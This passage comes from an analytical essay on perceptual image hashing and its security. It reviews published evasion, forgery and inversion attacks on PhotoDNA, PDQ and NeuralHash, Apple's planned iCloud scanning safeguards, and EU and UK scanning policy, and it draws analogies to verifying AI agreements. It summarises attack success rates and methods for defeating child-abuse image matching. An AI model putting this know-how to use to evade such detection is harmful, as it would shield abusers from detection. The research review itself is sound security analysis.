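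At a threshold of 30, evasion takes 31 changed bits and forgery takes about 98. At a threshold of 90, evasion takes 91 and forgery about 38. The two numbers add up to about 129, so making one attack harder makes the other easier. This arithmetic is rough because some bits are easier to change than others, and an evading attacker can choose which to change. It still helps explain why evasion has been the easier attack at the thresholds platforms are likely to use.

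A wider threshold also produces more accidental matches. Jain and colleagues estimated how many innocent pictures a scanner would wrongly flag each day on WhatsApp alone, assuming 4.5 billion pictures shared daily (the 2017 figure) and a list of 100,000 hashes. They used three thresholds, which differ between hashing algorithms.

| Hash | Narrowest threshold | Middle threshold | Widest threshold |
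|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1 million | 130 million | 1.6 billion |
| pHash | 2 million | 104 million | 3.3 billion |
| pHash, without rounding to bits | 18 million | 179 million | 660 million |
| aHash | 175 million | 496 million | 1.1 billion |
| dHash | 3 million | 106 million | 796 million |

Jain and colleagues conclude that thresholds wide enough to make their attack harder would probably lead to more than a billion wrongly flagged pictures a day. In the table, the estimate exceeds a billion for only three of the five hashes, and only at the widest threshold. Even in those cases, the attack moved nearly every picture far enough from its original to avoid a match. The estimates may be too low, because the researchers removed pictures with faces from their test collection, and faces produce unusually many accidental matches in PhotoDNA and NeuralHash.

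A very wide threshold would catch many of the altered pictures, but only because they happen to fall close to some other picture on the list. With a list of 500,000 hashes and the widest threshold, only 23% of altered pictures matched nothing on the list under PDQ, and 3% under pHash. Most innocent pictures would also match under pHash, which wrongly flagged 73% of them at this threshold even with the shorter list.

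### Forcing a match

An attacker can move the hash in any direction to avoid a match, but has to bring it close to a particular target to force one. Struppek and colleagues tested NeuralHash, using 20,580 photographs of dogs as a stand-in for the list of illegal pictures. They tried to alter each of 10,000 other photographs until its hash was identical to one on the list, and succeeded with 90.8%. Most of the altered pictures had patches of false colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hardly noticeable.

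The attack was easier because it targeted, for each photograph, whichever listed hash was already closest. That is a fair test of how easily someone could trigger any alarm, perhaps to frame a user or overwhelm reviewers, but weaker evidence of how easily they could match one particular entry. In an AI agreement, a developer with an undeclared model might also be content to match any model on the register.

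Prokos and colleagues attempted the harder task of finding a second preimage for a given target. Their attacks on PhotoDNA and PDQ used no knowledge of how either function works and needed only the target's hash, not the picture itself. They tried 30 random pairs of pictures with each function. With PDQ, they forced a match for all 30 in about three hours, but the altered pictures were noisy. With PhotoDNA, the altered pictures were of better quality, and each attempt took about four hours. The paper's text reports 17 successes out of 30 for PhotoDNA, but its tables give 25 to 27, depending on the version of the attack.

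These rates depend on generous thresholds. For PDQ, Prokos and colleagues counted any distance below 90 as a match. They could get smaller distances, even identical hashes, but the image degraded badly as they did. Their results therefore don't show that anyone can forge a clean-looking match at the recommended distance of 30.

PhotoDNA's thresholds are harder to compare. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used thresholds of 150 and 175 for the straight-line distance between two hashes, while Prokos and colleagues added up the differences between the hashes' 144 numbers and set a threshold of 1,800. With 144 numbers, the sum can be at most √144, or 12, times the straight-line distance, so a sum of 1,800 means a straight-line distance of at least 150. Some of the forged pairs that only just passed at 1,800 could therefore fail at 150 or 175.

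Zhang and colleagues used an even looser threshold for PhotoDNA in their main tests, a sum of 3,855. They forced matches for all 50 pairs with pHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA, and for 92% to 98% with NeuralHash, the only one of the four whose workings they used in the attack. But most of the forged PhotoDNA pairs were only just below the threshold, which corresponds to a straight-line distance of at least about 320. The closest pair of different photographs in Steinebach's general collection was 221 apart. A platform with a threshold of 150 or 175 would not have matched these forged pairs. The loose threshold also makes evasion harder, so their perfect evasion rate is stronger evidence than their perfect forgery rate.

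Zhang and colleagues also repeated the PhotoDNA attack at the threshold of 1,800 and again forced every match. Each match took about half an hour on an ordinary desktop processor, whereas Prokos and colleagues had needed four hours and a graphics card. The faster attack degraded the images more, because its alterations were more than twice as large.

### What changed for PhotoDNA in 2026

All these attacks on PhotoDNA relied on running leaked code without analysing it. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gave the first mathematical description of a function whose outputs are identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images. The function consists of linear pieces, so an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the hash. It also uses only the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values, so a change in colour that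 keeps this sum the same doesn't affect the hash.

Using this description, Deryck and colleagues made pairs of different pictures with exactly the same hash, and altered pictures to match a given hash exactly. They describe the results as visually appealing, and say the quality improves further if a near match is enough. They could also move a picture's hash far from the original's without visibly changing the picture. Their success rates were at or near 100%, and the attacks took seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. CyberInsider, a technology news site, reports that Microsoft confirmed at least some of the attacks work on the version now in use.

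The exact matches matter more than the speed because they pass even at a threshold of zero. As long as attackers could only produce near matches, Microsoft could make forgery harder by lowering the threshold. The same researchers can also move a hash far from its original, so changing the threshold no longer offers much protection against either attack.

Deryck and colleagues conclude that PhotoDNA is unreliable for detecting illicit content. Their conclusion holds when someone makes the effort to attack it. But Microsoft's scans still identified more than 26,000 items in 2024, so many people who share known abuse images evidently don't make that effort.

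### The case that these hashes are robust

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues argue in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) that earlier researchers criticised perceptual hashes unfairly by giving the attacker too much freedom. They point out that a black-box attack, in which the attacker doesn't know how the hash function works, may always succeed given enough distortion and enough attempts. In their own black-box tests of PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash on 100 ImageNet pictures, they allowed about 5,000 runs of the function per picture and rejected any result with a typical change of 0.1 or more per pixel.

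Under these limits, every attempt by Madden and colleagues to force a match failed on all three hashes. They required the forged hash to agree with the target on more than 90% of its bits, but with PDQ they failed even when they allowed up to 40% of the bits to differ. Prokos and colleagues succeeded with all 30 of their pairs under a standard stricter than this 40% allowance. According to Madden and colleagues, however, that attack needed about 600,000 runs for each PDQ picture and changed it by 0.42 per pixel, more than four times the limit Madden and colleagues set.

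They attribute the failures partly to jitter in perceptual hashes. A very small change to a picture may not affect the hash at all, and a slightly larger one flips a few bits more or less at random. An attacker with a limited number of runs therefore gets a noisy signal about which way to change the picture.

Their evasion results are more mixed than the title suggests. The table gives the success rate of their best attack by how much of the hash had to change.

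| Share of bits that had to change | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 100% | 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 92% | 1% | 28% |
| 40% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Madden and colleagues base their conclusions on the 30% row because most pairs of distinct pictures differ by more than that. Even by this standard, their attack evaded PhotoDNA for 92 of the 100 pictures. An attacker only needs to change the hash by more than the platform's threshold, which may be lower than 30%. PDQ's recommended threshold of 30 bits is about 12% of its length, so the success rate at that threshold is somewhere between 10% and 64%. Against a system that accepted only exact NeuralHash matches, the success rate would be at least 99%. PhotoDNA's percentages can't be converted to its usual thresholds, because platforms probably don't compare its hashes bit by bit.

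The two camps' evasion results seem to differ mainly because of the number of runs they allowed. Jain and colleagues allowed up to eight million runs per picture, although most pictures needed only a small fraction of that, and evaded PDQ for 73% of pictures at its widest threshold (about 35% of the bits). Madden and colleagues used the same limit on distortion but only 5,000 runs, and did so for 1%. On forgery, the limits on runs and distortion both matter, and the results don't separate their effects.

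Whether 5,000 runs is realistic depends on where the function is. Someone who has to upload each attempt to a platform's server would struggle to make even that many, because every failed attempt to disguise an illegal picture could lead to a report. Someone with the function on their own phone or computer faces no such limit. Madden and colleagues say slow software limited how many runs they could do, so the figure partly reflects their own tools. They also argue that black-box attacks are the realistic case because companies keep the details secret. But NeuralHash was extracted before Apple launched its scanning system, and PhotoDNA's code has been public since a leak in 2021.

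The 2026 results support Madden and colleagues' assumption that knowing the hash function makes a large difference. Before Sun and colleagues added their defence, white-box evasion succeeded 98.6% of the time on average across the eight hashes, and black-box evasion only 20.6%. But Deryck and colleagues have undermined another part of the argument by supplying that knowledge for PhotoDNA, the most widely used of the three hashes. Their work doesn't contradict the black-box results, but it makes them much less relevant to PhotoDNA.

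A developer under an AI agreement could be in the strongest of these positions. It would have its own model and data, and if the verifier published the test, it could run it in private as often as it liked. To pass off an undeclared model as a declared one, it would have to force a match, which was the harder task with images. But much of that difficulty came from having to keep the picture presentable. A dishonest developer would instead have to keep its model useful, and the image experiments can't show how hard that would be.

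## What can be learned from a fingerprint that was meant to reveal nothing?

Perceptual hashes reveal more about pictures than some organisations that use them have claimed. Researchers have recovered a picture's rough outline and composition from its PhotoDNA hash alone. They have also produced convincing faces from hashes, but much of the detail in those faces is a guess based on other people's photographs.

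Organisations often exchange hashes when they can't exchange the pictures, so it matters whether a hash can be reversed. Microsoft describes a PhotoDNA hash as "not reversible", and according to its *PhotoDNA FAQ*, nobody can reverse engineer the images that customers send to its cloud service. Whether later results disprove this depends on what counts as reversing a hash. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel set a strict standard, under which an attacker should be unable to reconstruct the picture or infer anything meaningful about it. A hash that reveals a blurry outline fails that standard, even if few people would call the outline a recreation of the picture.

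Early research seemed to support Microsoft. Nadeem, Franqueira and Zhai (2019), in *Privacy Verification of PhotoDNA Based on Machine Learning*, tried to classify pictures from their hashes and were right 57.20% of the time. They concluded that PhotoDNA resists this kind of attack. But the significance of that figure depends on the number of classes, since it is only a little better than guessing between two equally common classes and nearly six times better than guessing among ten. Nadeem and colleagues also tested only classification, and a program that can't name what a picture shows might still recover an outline that a person would recognise. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that Struppek and colleagues later classified pictures from their NeuralHash values with at most 52% success in some categories. Other researchers cite that result as evidence that hashes do leak information.

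### Real outlines and invented detail

*Inverting PhotoDNA* (Athalye, 2021) tested Microsoft's claim by training a neural network to produce a picture from a hash. The pictures were about as good as thumbnails and showed rough faces and body shapes. Athalye picked most of the published examples for their quality but added five random ones to show how the network did on average.

The hash can't have supplied all the detail in these pictures. It has 1,152 bits, while an uncompressed 100-by-100-pixel colour picture, the size Athalye produced, takes 240,000. The network added the remaining detail from what it had learned from its training pictures. When Athalye trained the network only on celebrity portraits, it tended to produce faces even from hashes of other things. When he trained it on pictures from Reddit, many of which were "image unavailable" notices, traces of the notices appeared in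 some results.

Colour is the clearest example of invented detail in a reconstructed image. PhotoDNA uses only the sum of each pixel's colour values, so any colour in the reconstruction is a guess, even if it looks natural.

Athalye got the best results when the training pictures resembled the hidden one. But networks trained on general photographs, or on a mixture of portraits, general photographs and Reddit pictures, could still reproduce a face. Knowing what kind of picture to expect helps an attacker but isn't essential.

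In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) inverted PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash and aHash, a simple hash much like Ofcom's five-by-five example. They knew of no earlier inversion of PDQ or NeuralHash. They used consumer-grade hardware and only 1,000 celebrity portraits for training. They report that the reconstructions clearly show features such as hair length, hair colour and face shape, along with some of the background.

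They measured likeness by hashing each reconstruction and its original and calculating the share of bits that matched. The table gives their averages for three hashes. The last column converts their best PDQ scores into distances.

| Hash they inverted | Agreement under aHash | Agreement under PDQ | Agreement under NeuralHash | Closest PDQ distance to an original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aHash | 96.4% | 57.7% | 68.1% | 72 bits |
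| PDQ | 65.6% | 54.8% | 59.9% | 78 bits |
| NeuralHash | 71.4% | 53.2% | 72.6% | 84 bits |
| PhotoDNA | 87.0% | 61.3% | 73.9% | 70 bits |

Two unrelated pictures agree on about half their bits by chance, so a score of 50% does not show that half of the image's features were reconstructed, as Hawkes and colleagues argue. Portraits agree slightly more often. The bias Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured in NeuralHash implies that two unrelated portraits from the same celebrity collection agree on roughly 54% of its bits. The 73.9% for PhotoDNA is far enough above this to reflect real information about the particular portrait. The 59.9% for PDQ is much weaker evidence, since a reconstruction might score that well just by looking like a typical portrait.

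PDQ was the strictest of the three measures. The closest reconstruction in the experiment was 70 bits from its original, more than twice the recommended threshold of 30, so a platform using PDQ would not have recognised any of the reconstructions as copies.

Madden and colleagues are more sceptical about inversion. They had some success with handwritten digits and celebrity portraits, but only from PhotoDNA hashes, and they could not match the reconstructed faces to the real ones. They recovered nothing meaningful from hashes of varied photographs. They argue that the network mostly reproduces what its training pictures have in common, and that Athalye was misled by using only celebrity portraits. But Athalye also used general photographs and pictures from Reddit, so their argument can't fully explain the disagreement. Neither Madden and colleagues nor Hawkes and colleagues report asking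 people or face-recognition software to pick the right person from a set of candidates, which would be a more direct test of whether the reconstructed faces identify anyone.

In 2026, Deryck and colleagues recovered the rough shapes of images from their PhotoDNA hashes, and say this disproves the claim that PhotoDNA is irreversible. CyberInsider describes the results as "recognizable shapes and composition", which is far less detail than an identifiable face. The researchers worked from their own mathematical description of PhotoDNA, so it is hard to dismiss the shapes as something a network had learned from other pictures.

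### The risk for people who report their own images

NCMEC runs a service called Take It Down for people who fear that someone will share sexual images taken of them before they turned 18. The user's own device computes a PDQ hash, and the image never leaves it. Platforms including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok then check uploads against the hash. Hawkes and colleagues report that the service received 89,000 hashes in 2023, and that NCMEC told users on the service's website that nobody could recreate an image from its hash. The researchers wrote to NCMEC twice that year about their results and received no reply.

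They recommend treating hashes almost as carefully as the images, and advise people to report only images that are already online or that they have serious reason to believe will be soon. PDQ gave the weakest reconstructions on two of their three measures, so the present danger from a leaked hash is probably smaller than this advice suggests. But nobody can take back a leaked hash, and better methods might later recover more from it.

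### Why matching and secrecy conflict

Anyone who arranges the 25 bits of Ofcom's example hash in a five-by-five grid gets a crude picture of which parts of the original were light and which were dark. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* puts PhotoDNA in the same family, since PhotoDNA also divides an image into squares and computes a number for each one.

Other designs can hide the layout better, but they still have to give similar pictures similar hashes. Anyone who holds a hash can therefore guess at the picture, hash the guess and use the distance between the two hashes to improve the guess. Attackers force a false match in much the same way.

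A hash's effective length n′, which measures how rarely it confuses unrelated pictures, also sets a minimum on how much it reveals:

information in the hash ≥ n′ bits

For a false-match rate of one in 50 billion comparisons, n′ has to be about 35.5. That is enough information to narrow 50 billion equally likely pictures down to about one. A cryptographic hash contains at least as much information, but nobody knows how to use it except by testing guesses. A perceptual hash function gives similar pictures similar hashes, so a neural network can learn to recover some of this information.

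A shorter hash reveals less but confuses more pictures with one another. *MONET* (2026), which presents a collection of images for training AI, used a 64-bit hash to find duplicates. The hash recorded only the coarse layout of each picture, and at higher thresholds it grouped unrelated pictures that shared a layout. Madden and colleagues found that longer hashes leaked more, and they recommend shorter ones for privacy. Length isn't the only factor, though. In tests by Hawkes and colleagues, the 96-bit NeuralHash gave better reconstructions than the 256-bit PDQ on two of the three measures.

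Madden and colleagues also propose flipping some of a hash's bits at random. On varied photographs, when a tenth of PhotoDNA's bits were flipped, the reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.41 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Flipping a fifth reduced it to 0.26. But flipping bits also makes real copies harder to recognise. A tenth of PDQ's bits is about 26, which would use up most of the recommended threshold of 30 before anyone had edited the picture.

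### Comparing lists without showing them

Hawkes and colleagues propose protecting the hashes with *private set intersection*, in which two parties compare lists and learn only which entries they share. In one standard design, each party scrambles its entries with a secret key and passes them to the other, which scrambles them again with its own key. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so shared entries end up identical and the rest look random.

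With Take It Down, a platform would learn which of its own pictures users had reported, but nothing about reported pictures it didn't have. This would take a lot of computing, because a user reports a few pictures but a large platform stores billions. Hawkes and colleagues suggest that NCMEC could do part of the work, but in 2024 they knew of no method designed for both an outside helper and lists of such unequal length. In *SoK*, a survey of 20 methods that use an outside server, Hawkes and Weinert (2026) warn that running the comparison directly between the two parties can be unreasonably slow.

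Ordinary private set intersection also finds only exact matches. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) points out that widely used products already check privately whether a password has appeared in a leak, and that the same techniques would work for exact copies of known images. But an exact comparison would miss a copy whose perceptual hash differed from the listed one by a single bit.

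Researchers are working on versions that accept near matches. *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* (2026) says this work is still at a comparatively early stage and that inefficiency is holding back practical use. *Increasing Adversarial Uncertainty to Scale Private Similarity Testing* (2021) reports that an early system for comparing PDQ hashes privately took 27.5 seconds to check one picture against a list of about a million. At that speed, a platform receiving a billion pictures a day would need to run more than 300,000 checks at once.

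Even a fast version would not stop a party from filling its own list with guesses. A party that entered a million invented or suspected items would learn which of them were on the other party's list.

### What an inspector might learn

An AI inspection would face the same conflict, with a developer's trade or security secrets in place of private photographs. The image experiments are a reason to expect some leakage, but they didn't involve datasets or AI models, so they can't show how much.

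Suppose a developer gave the verifier a similarity fingerprint of every document in its training data. The verifier could fingerprint its own documents and look for near matches, which might reveal the sources the developer had paid for. If the developer worked for a defence ministry, near matches might reveal the subjects of classified files. A fingerprint of a model's weights would have to stay similar when the developer trained the model further, so it could show that a company had secretly built its product on a competitor's model. Activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input, depend on the input as well as the model, so fingerprints of them might reveal what users were asking about.

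Athalye's results also suggest that how much a fingerprint leaks would depend on who received it. His network did best when it had trained on similar pictures, so a state that had trained similar models would probably learn the most from another's fingerprints. In a treaty between rivals, the verifier could be such a state. Inspection records might also still exist when someone breaks the methods that had made them seem safe. PhotoDNA had been in use for about twelve years when Athalye published his inversion.

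A cryptographic commitment avoids this leak if the developer mixes in a random value first:

c = h(r ‖ x)

Here x is the record, r is a long random value, ‖ joins two values end to end, and h is a cryptographic hash function. The developer hands over c in advance and reveals x and r when it opens the commitment.

The random value matters because many records are easy to guess. If x were the number of chips in a data centre and the verifier knew it was below a million, the verifier could hash every possible number in seconds to find the one that gave c. With a secret 256-bit r, the verifier would also have to guess r, out of 2^256 possibilities. Training data has the same weakness, because much of it may come from public web pages that the verifier could also download and hash. Each document needs its own random value. If they all shared one, revealing it to open a single document would let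 the verifier test guesses about all the others.

Once the developer opens a commitment, the verifier can confirm an exact match but can't recognise a near copy, such as a slightly retrained model or a document with one spelling corrected. Before then, the verifier can't detect even exact duplicates, because the random values give the same document a different commitment each time.

A verifier therefore couldn't search a committed dataset for forbidden texts without help. The developer would have to reveal the documents, or the two sides would need a system that compared them with the forbidden texts in secret and gave the verifier only the answer. Even a yes or no would reveal something about the dataset, and a verifier who could ask unlimited questions could gradually work out what was in it.

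## Which safeguards around the hash worked, and against what?

Apple never launched its scanning system, so we don't know how its safeguards would have performed in use. Judging by the design, they would have made it hard for an accidental or forged match to get an innocent person reported for harmless pictures. But they would have done almost nothing to prevent evasion, and one of them would have made it easier.

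### How Apple planned to check a match

According to Apple, the encrypted hash list on each iPhone would have prevented even the phone from determining whether a photo matched. Each uploaded photo would have carried a "safety voucher" containing the encrypted result and a low-resolution copy of the photo. Apple's servers could have opened an account's matching vouchers only after the number of matches passed the threshold of 30. Below that number, Apple couldn't even have counted the matches, because the phone would sometimes have substituted fake vouchers that the servers couldn't distinguish from real ones.

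Once an account passed the threshold, Apple would use a second, secret hash to compare the low-resolution copies with the known abuse images. Its reviewers would look at any copies that matched. If they saw abuse images, they would disable the account and report the user to NCMEC.

*crypto in context* notes that few people questioned the soundness of Apple's security proofs. But those proofs are about who can decrypt what, and they can't show that a match is correct or that the list contains only abuse images.

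The table sets each safeguard against three problems. The entries are inferences from Apple's design and from the published attacks.

| Safeguard | Accidental match | Planted match | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 matches required | Strong if errors are independent | Forger must plant more than 30 | Helps the evader |
| Second, secret hash | Strong if its errors differ from the first hash's | Forger can't test against it | No help |
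| Human review | Strong | Stops harmless pictures, but not real abuse images | No help |
| Encrypted list | No help | Hides the targets from some forgers | Little help |

### Requiring 30 matches

Suppose a user has N photos, and each has a probability p of matching the list by accident. The expected number of false matches is λ = N × p. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least 30 is roughly

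λ³⁰ × e^(−λ) / 30!

With 100,000 photos and Apple's cautious assumption of one error per million, the expected number of errors (λ) is 0.1 and the chance is about 3 in 10^63. A user would need nearly six million photos for the chance to reach one in a trillion.

Now suppose the same 100,000 photos consist of 2,000 groups of 50 nearly identical shots, and that all the photos in a group match or fail to match together. The expected number of false matches is still 0.1. But if each photo counts separately, a single falsely matching group is now enough to pass the threshold, and the chance of having one is 2,000 in a million, or 1 in 500.

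Real photo libraries fall between these extremes. People take many shots of the same scene, but NeuralHash gave different hashes to most of the similar portraits that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested. A whole group of similar photos would therefore rarely match together.

The threshold can also fail because false matches are more common for some users than for others. At the rate measured for celebrity portraits, and with a million hashes on the list, a user with 50,000 portraits would have about 31 false matches on average. Apple's test suggests that ordinary photographs produce far fewer, but a threshold chosen for average users may not protect unusual ones. An AI inspector who waited for 30 alarms before acting would have the same problem if all 30 came from chips running the same unusual but permitted program.

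Requiring 30 matches makes an accidental false alarm almost impossible if errors are independent, but a forger produces the errors deliberately, so the requirement only multiplies the forger's work by about 30. At the success rate Struppek and colleagues achieved with NeuralHash, about 34 attempts would yield 31 matching pictures. The forger also has to get the victim to keep the pictures and upload them to iCloud.

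The threshold helps people who really have abuse images. A person with 29 listed images would never come to Apple's attention. A person who altered 1,000 listed images to avoid a match, and succeeded with 98% of them, would have about 20 matches, which is also below the threshold.

### The second hash

Apple responded to the first NeuralHash collision by pointing to the second hash. It told the news site Motherboard that it had never meant NeuralHash to be secret, and that a non-public algorithm on its servers would check any matches, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM system tricked, but easy to guard against*. But Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version of NeuralHash to have collisions too, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*.

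Brad Dwyer of Roboflow tested a possible second check by running the two colliding pictures through CLIP, an OpenAI network that relates images to text. CLIP easily distinguished them. The result is encouraging, but whoever made the pair was trying to fool only NeuralHash, so it doesn't show how CLIP would do against someone trying to fool both.

The second hash helps only if pictures that fool the first are unlikely to fool it too. The blog Educated Guesswork points out that if the second hash were a cryptographic hash of the first one's output, the two values would look unrelated, yet every collision in the first would also be a collision in the second. The blog's "wild guess" was that Apple's secret hash had a similar structure to NeuralHash but used different features of the picture. It suggested that Apple publish figures on how much the two overlapped. Apple's security review calls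 the second hash independent but gives no such figures.

The errors of different hashes may not be fully independent. NeuralHash and PhotoDNA work very differently, yet both made false matches among portraits and none among pictures without people. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel didn't report whether the same pairs produced false matches in both. In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of client-side scanning, Abelson, Anderson and 12 other security researchers cite work by Hao and colleagues showing that an alteration that disrupts one perceptual hash is likely to disrupt many others.

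Even a fully independent second hash wouldn't have caught evaders, because Apple planned to use it only on pictures that had already matched. Suppose two independent hashes each miss 10% of copies and each wrongly match one innocent picture in a million. A system that flags a picture only when both match will wrongly flag one innocent picture in a trillion, but it will miss 19% of copies. A system that flags a picture when either matches will miss only 1% of copies, but it will wrongly flag two innocent pictures in a million. Apple chose the first arrangement, which protects innocent users better but misses more copies.

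### Human review

Human review is the best protection against both accidental and forged matches, because a reviewer can see that a picture of a dog isn't an abuse image, whatever its hash. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute, told Motherboard that a forger could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers with junk pictures until the company found a way to filter them out.

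Educated Guesswork predicts that human review would prevent most false reports to the police but would work poorly if the volume of junk were huge. Abelson and colleagues note that false alarms are a standard way to disable alarm systems, and that Facebook already had 15,000 human moderators. Apple's other safeguards would have helped, since a forger would have needed to push each account past 30 matches and then get the pictures past the second hash.

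Reviewers can't help someone who has received real abuse images from an enemy. Abelson and colleagues report that people already harass journalists by sending them such images and then reporting the journalists to the authorities. All of Apple's checks would have confirmed these matches, because they would have been correct, and a hash doesn't show how someone came to have a picture.

### Keeping the list and the algorithm secret

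Apple encrypted the list so that nobody could read the hashes off a phone and use them as targets. But a forger needs only one target, and anyone who has a listed picture and a copy of NeuralHash can compute its hash. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues point out in *Investigating the Risks of Client-Side Scanning for the Use Case NeuralHash* that someone with a large enough collection of abuse images could obtain at least part of the list this way. Encryption therefore works best against forgers who are unwilling to handle illegal material.

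It does little against evaders. They can't find out which of their pictures are on the list, but they can alter every picture and check that its hash has moved away from the original's.

Educated Guesswork names only one main defence against evasion, keeping NeuralHash secret. Secrecy would have conflicted with Apple's promise that outside researchers could inspect the phone's software and confirm that it compared photos only with the official list. Educated Guesswork notes that this promise depended on people being able to reverse engineer the software. Apple put the public hash on the phone, where users wanted reassurance, and the secret one on its servers, where it would hinder forgers, but an evader had to beat only the public hash.

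Microsoft kept PhotoDNA secret for much longer. From 2009 until the leak in 2021, outsiders without access couldn't test alterations on their own computers. Forging a match took half an hour or more with the leaked program, but only seconds or minutes with the full description from 2026. So secrecy probably delayed the public attacks and made them slower. Nobody knows whether anyone attacked PhotoDNA privately in the meantime, since a successful evasion leaves no trace in the platform's records.

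Because PhotoDNA was kept secret, it lacked outside testing. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel know of no independent, rigorous evaluation that confirmed its advertised error rate. If researchers had been able to study PhotoDNA in 2010, they might have found its weakness with faces while it was still easy to replace.

Abelson and colleagues cite an old rule of cryptography, that a designer should assume the enemy knows the system and keep only the key secret. A leaked key is easy to change, but changing a hash function means hashing every listed picture again, which platforms can't do themselves because they hold only the hashes. An AI verifier would have a similar choice between publishing its test, which would let developers practise against it, and asking developers to trust a test that few outsiders had examined.

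### Who controls the list

Apple assumed somebody might put the wrong pictures on the list, by mistake or under pressure from a government. It couldn't check this itself, because in the United States NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation that may legally hold the images. Apple therefore planned to accept only hashes supplied independently by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments. According to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*, Apple added this rule after critics objected to its original plan to rely on NCMEC alone.

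Every iPhone would have received the same list as part of the operating system, so Apple couldn't have given one suspect a different version. Apple's promised audit would have confirmed how it had assembled the list, but not what the pictures showed. Two organisations might also accept a poisoned entry in good faith, such as an abuse image that somebody had altered so that its hash matched that of a protest photograph.

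Apple again relied on human review. Its reviewers didn't have the listed pictures, so they could judge only whether the user's photo showed abuse. If a protest photograph matched the list, they would not report the user. A government that wanted to find protesters would therefore have to corrupt the list and force Apple's reviewers to cooperate, and Apple said it would refuse such requests.

Abelson and colleagues doubt that a company could keep this promise. They argue that companies eventually have to comply with the demands of countries where they have large sales or employ staff. Their main example of expansion is Green Dam, a program that China required on new PCs from 2009. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. Green Dam didn't have Apple's safeguards,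 so it is better evidence of what a government may want from a scanner than of whether Apple would have given in. The critics also make a more general point that is harder to answer, which is that once the scanner is on every phone, only a policy decision stops it from searching for something else.

They also argue that a secret list is incompatible with accountability. In their view, qualified outsiders willing to challenge the list would need to see the pictures behind it, and the law would have to give them a safe place to do so. Cryptography offers a partial alternative. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents ways for an operator to prove that named outside groups had approved a list, to prove that a particular lawful picture was not on it, and to notify users eventually of false matches.

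The second kind of proof should expose a poisoned entry, because the operator couldn't prove that the protest photograph's hash was absent. But someone would first have to think to ask about that photograph, and the operator would have to agree to answer. None of these proofs would reveal the opposite corruption, which Abelson and colleagues also describe, where someone keeps material that belongs on the list from being added.

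### Careless and determined offenders

Defenders of scanning can accept most of this and still think scanning is worthwhile. Many people who share known abuse images don't alter them, and matching finds those images with little effort. Abelson and colleagues themselves note that Facebook reported more than 20 million suspected cases in 2020. They add that there are no proper statistics on the outcomes of such reports, so it is hard to say how many led to an arrest or protected a child.

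In its *EU academic letter response*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection recalls that critics once made similar predictions about PhotoDNA, and that the "false positive apocalypse has never materialized." The available figures support this for ordinary use on company servers, since Google's reviewers rejected only about one flagged item in 100. They don't measure how the same hashes would perform under attack, or how a system would perform when looking for previously unlisted images.

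The totals also can't show what share of offenders the scanners catch, because a platform can't count the people who hid. Apple's plan depended heavily on offenders being careless, because anyone could avoid it by not using iCloud Photos. Educated Guesswork concludes that the whole design assumed that nobody would really try to evade it. Abelson and colleagues expect that if only some apps scan, motivated groups will move to one that doesn't, and the general public will be left under surveillance.

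There may still be enough careless offenders to justify scanning, particularly on servers where the company can already see the pictures. It is harder to justify putting a scanner on everyone's phone to catch people who are trying to hide. A government that cheated on an AI agreement would be much more like the people trying to hide than the careless offenders.

### Where scanning stands in late 2026

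Apple delayed its scanning plan in September 2021, after the first attacks on NeuralHash appeared, and abandoned it in December 2022. In August 2023 it told Heat Initiative, a group campaigning for scanning, that searching for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Abelson and colleagues had made much the same argument two years earlier.

In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom to order a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages. While Parliament was considering the law, the government said that Ofcom could issue such an order only where technically feasible.

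EU law allows companies to scan messages but doesn't require it. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that member states adopted the current rules in July, and that they exempt end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal. The rules expire on 3 April 2028. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan messages under these rules.

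The EU is also negotiating a permanent law, which opponents call Chat Control. In November 2025, the member states stopped asking for compulsory scanning of all private messages, according to a report that Tsai (2025) quotes in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*. They now want to make voluntary scanning permanent. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net community, 2026) describes a leaked German cable in which at least nine governments wanted to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Hash matching is useful only for finding known images. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and to specific users, with approval in advance. Rudl reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) that Parliament insists on a judge's approval.

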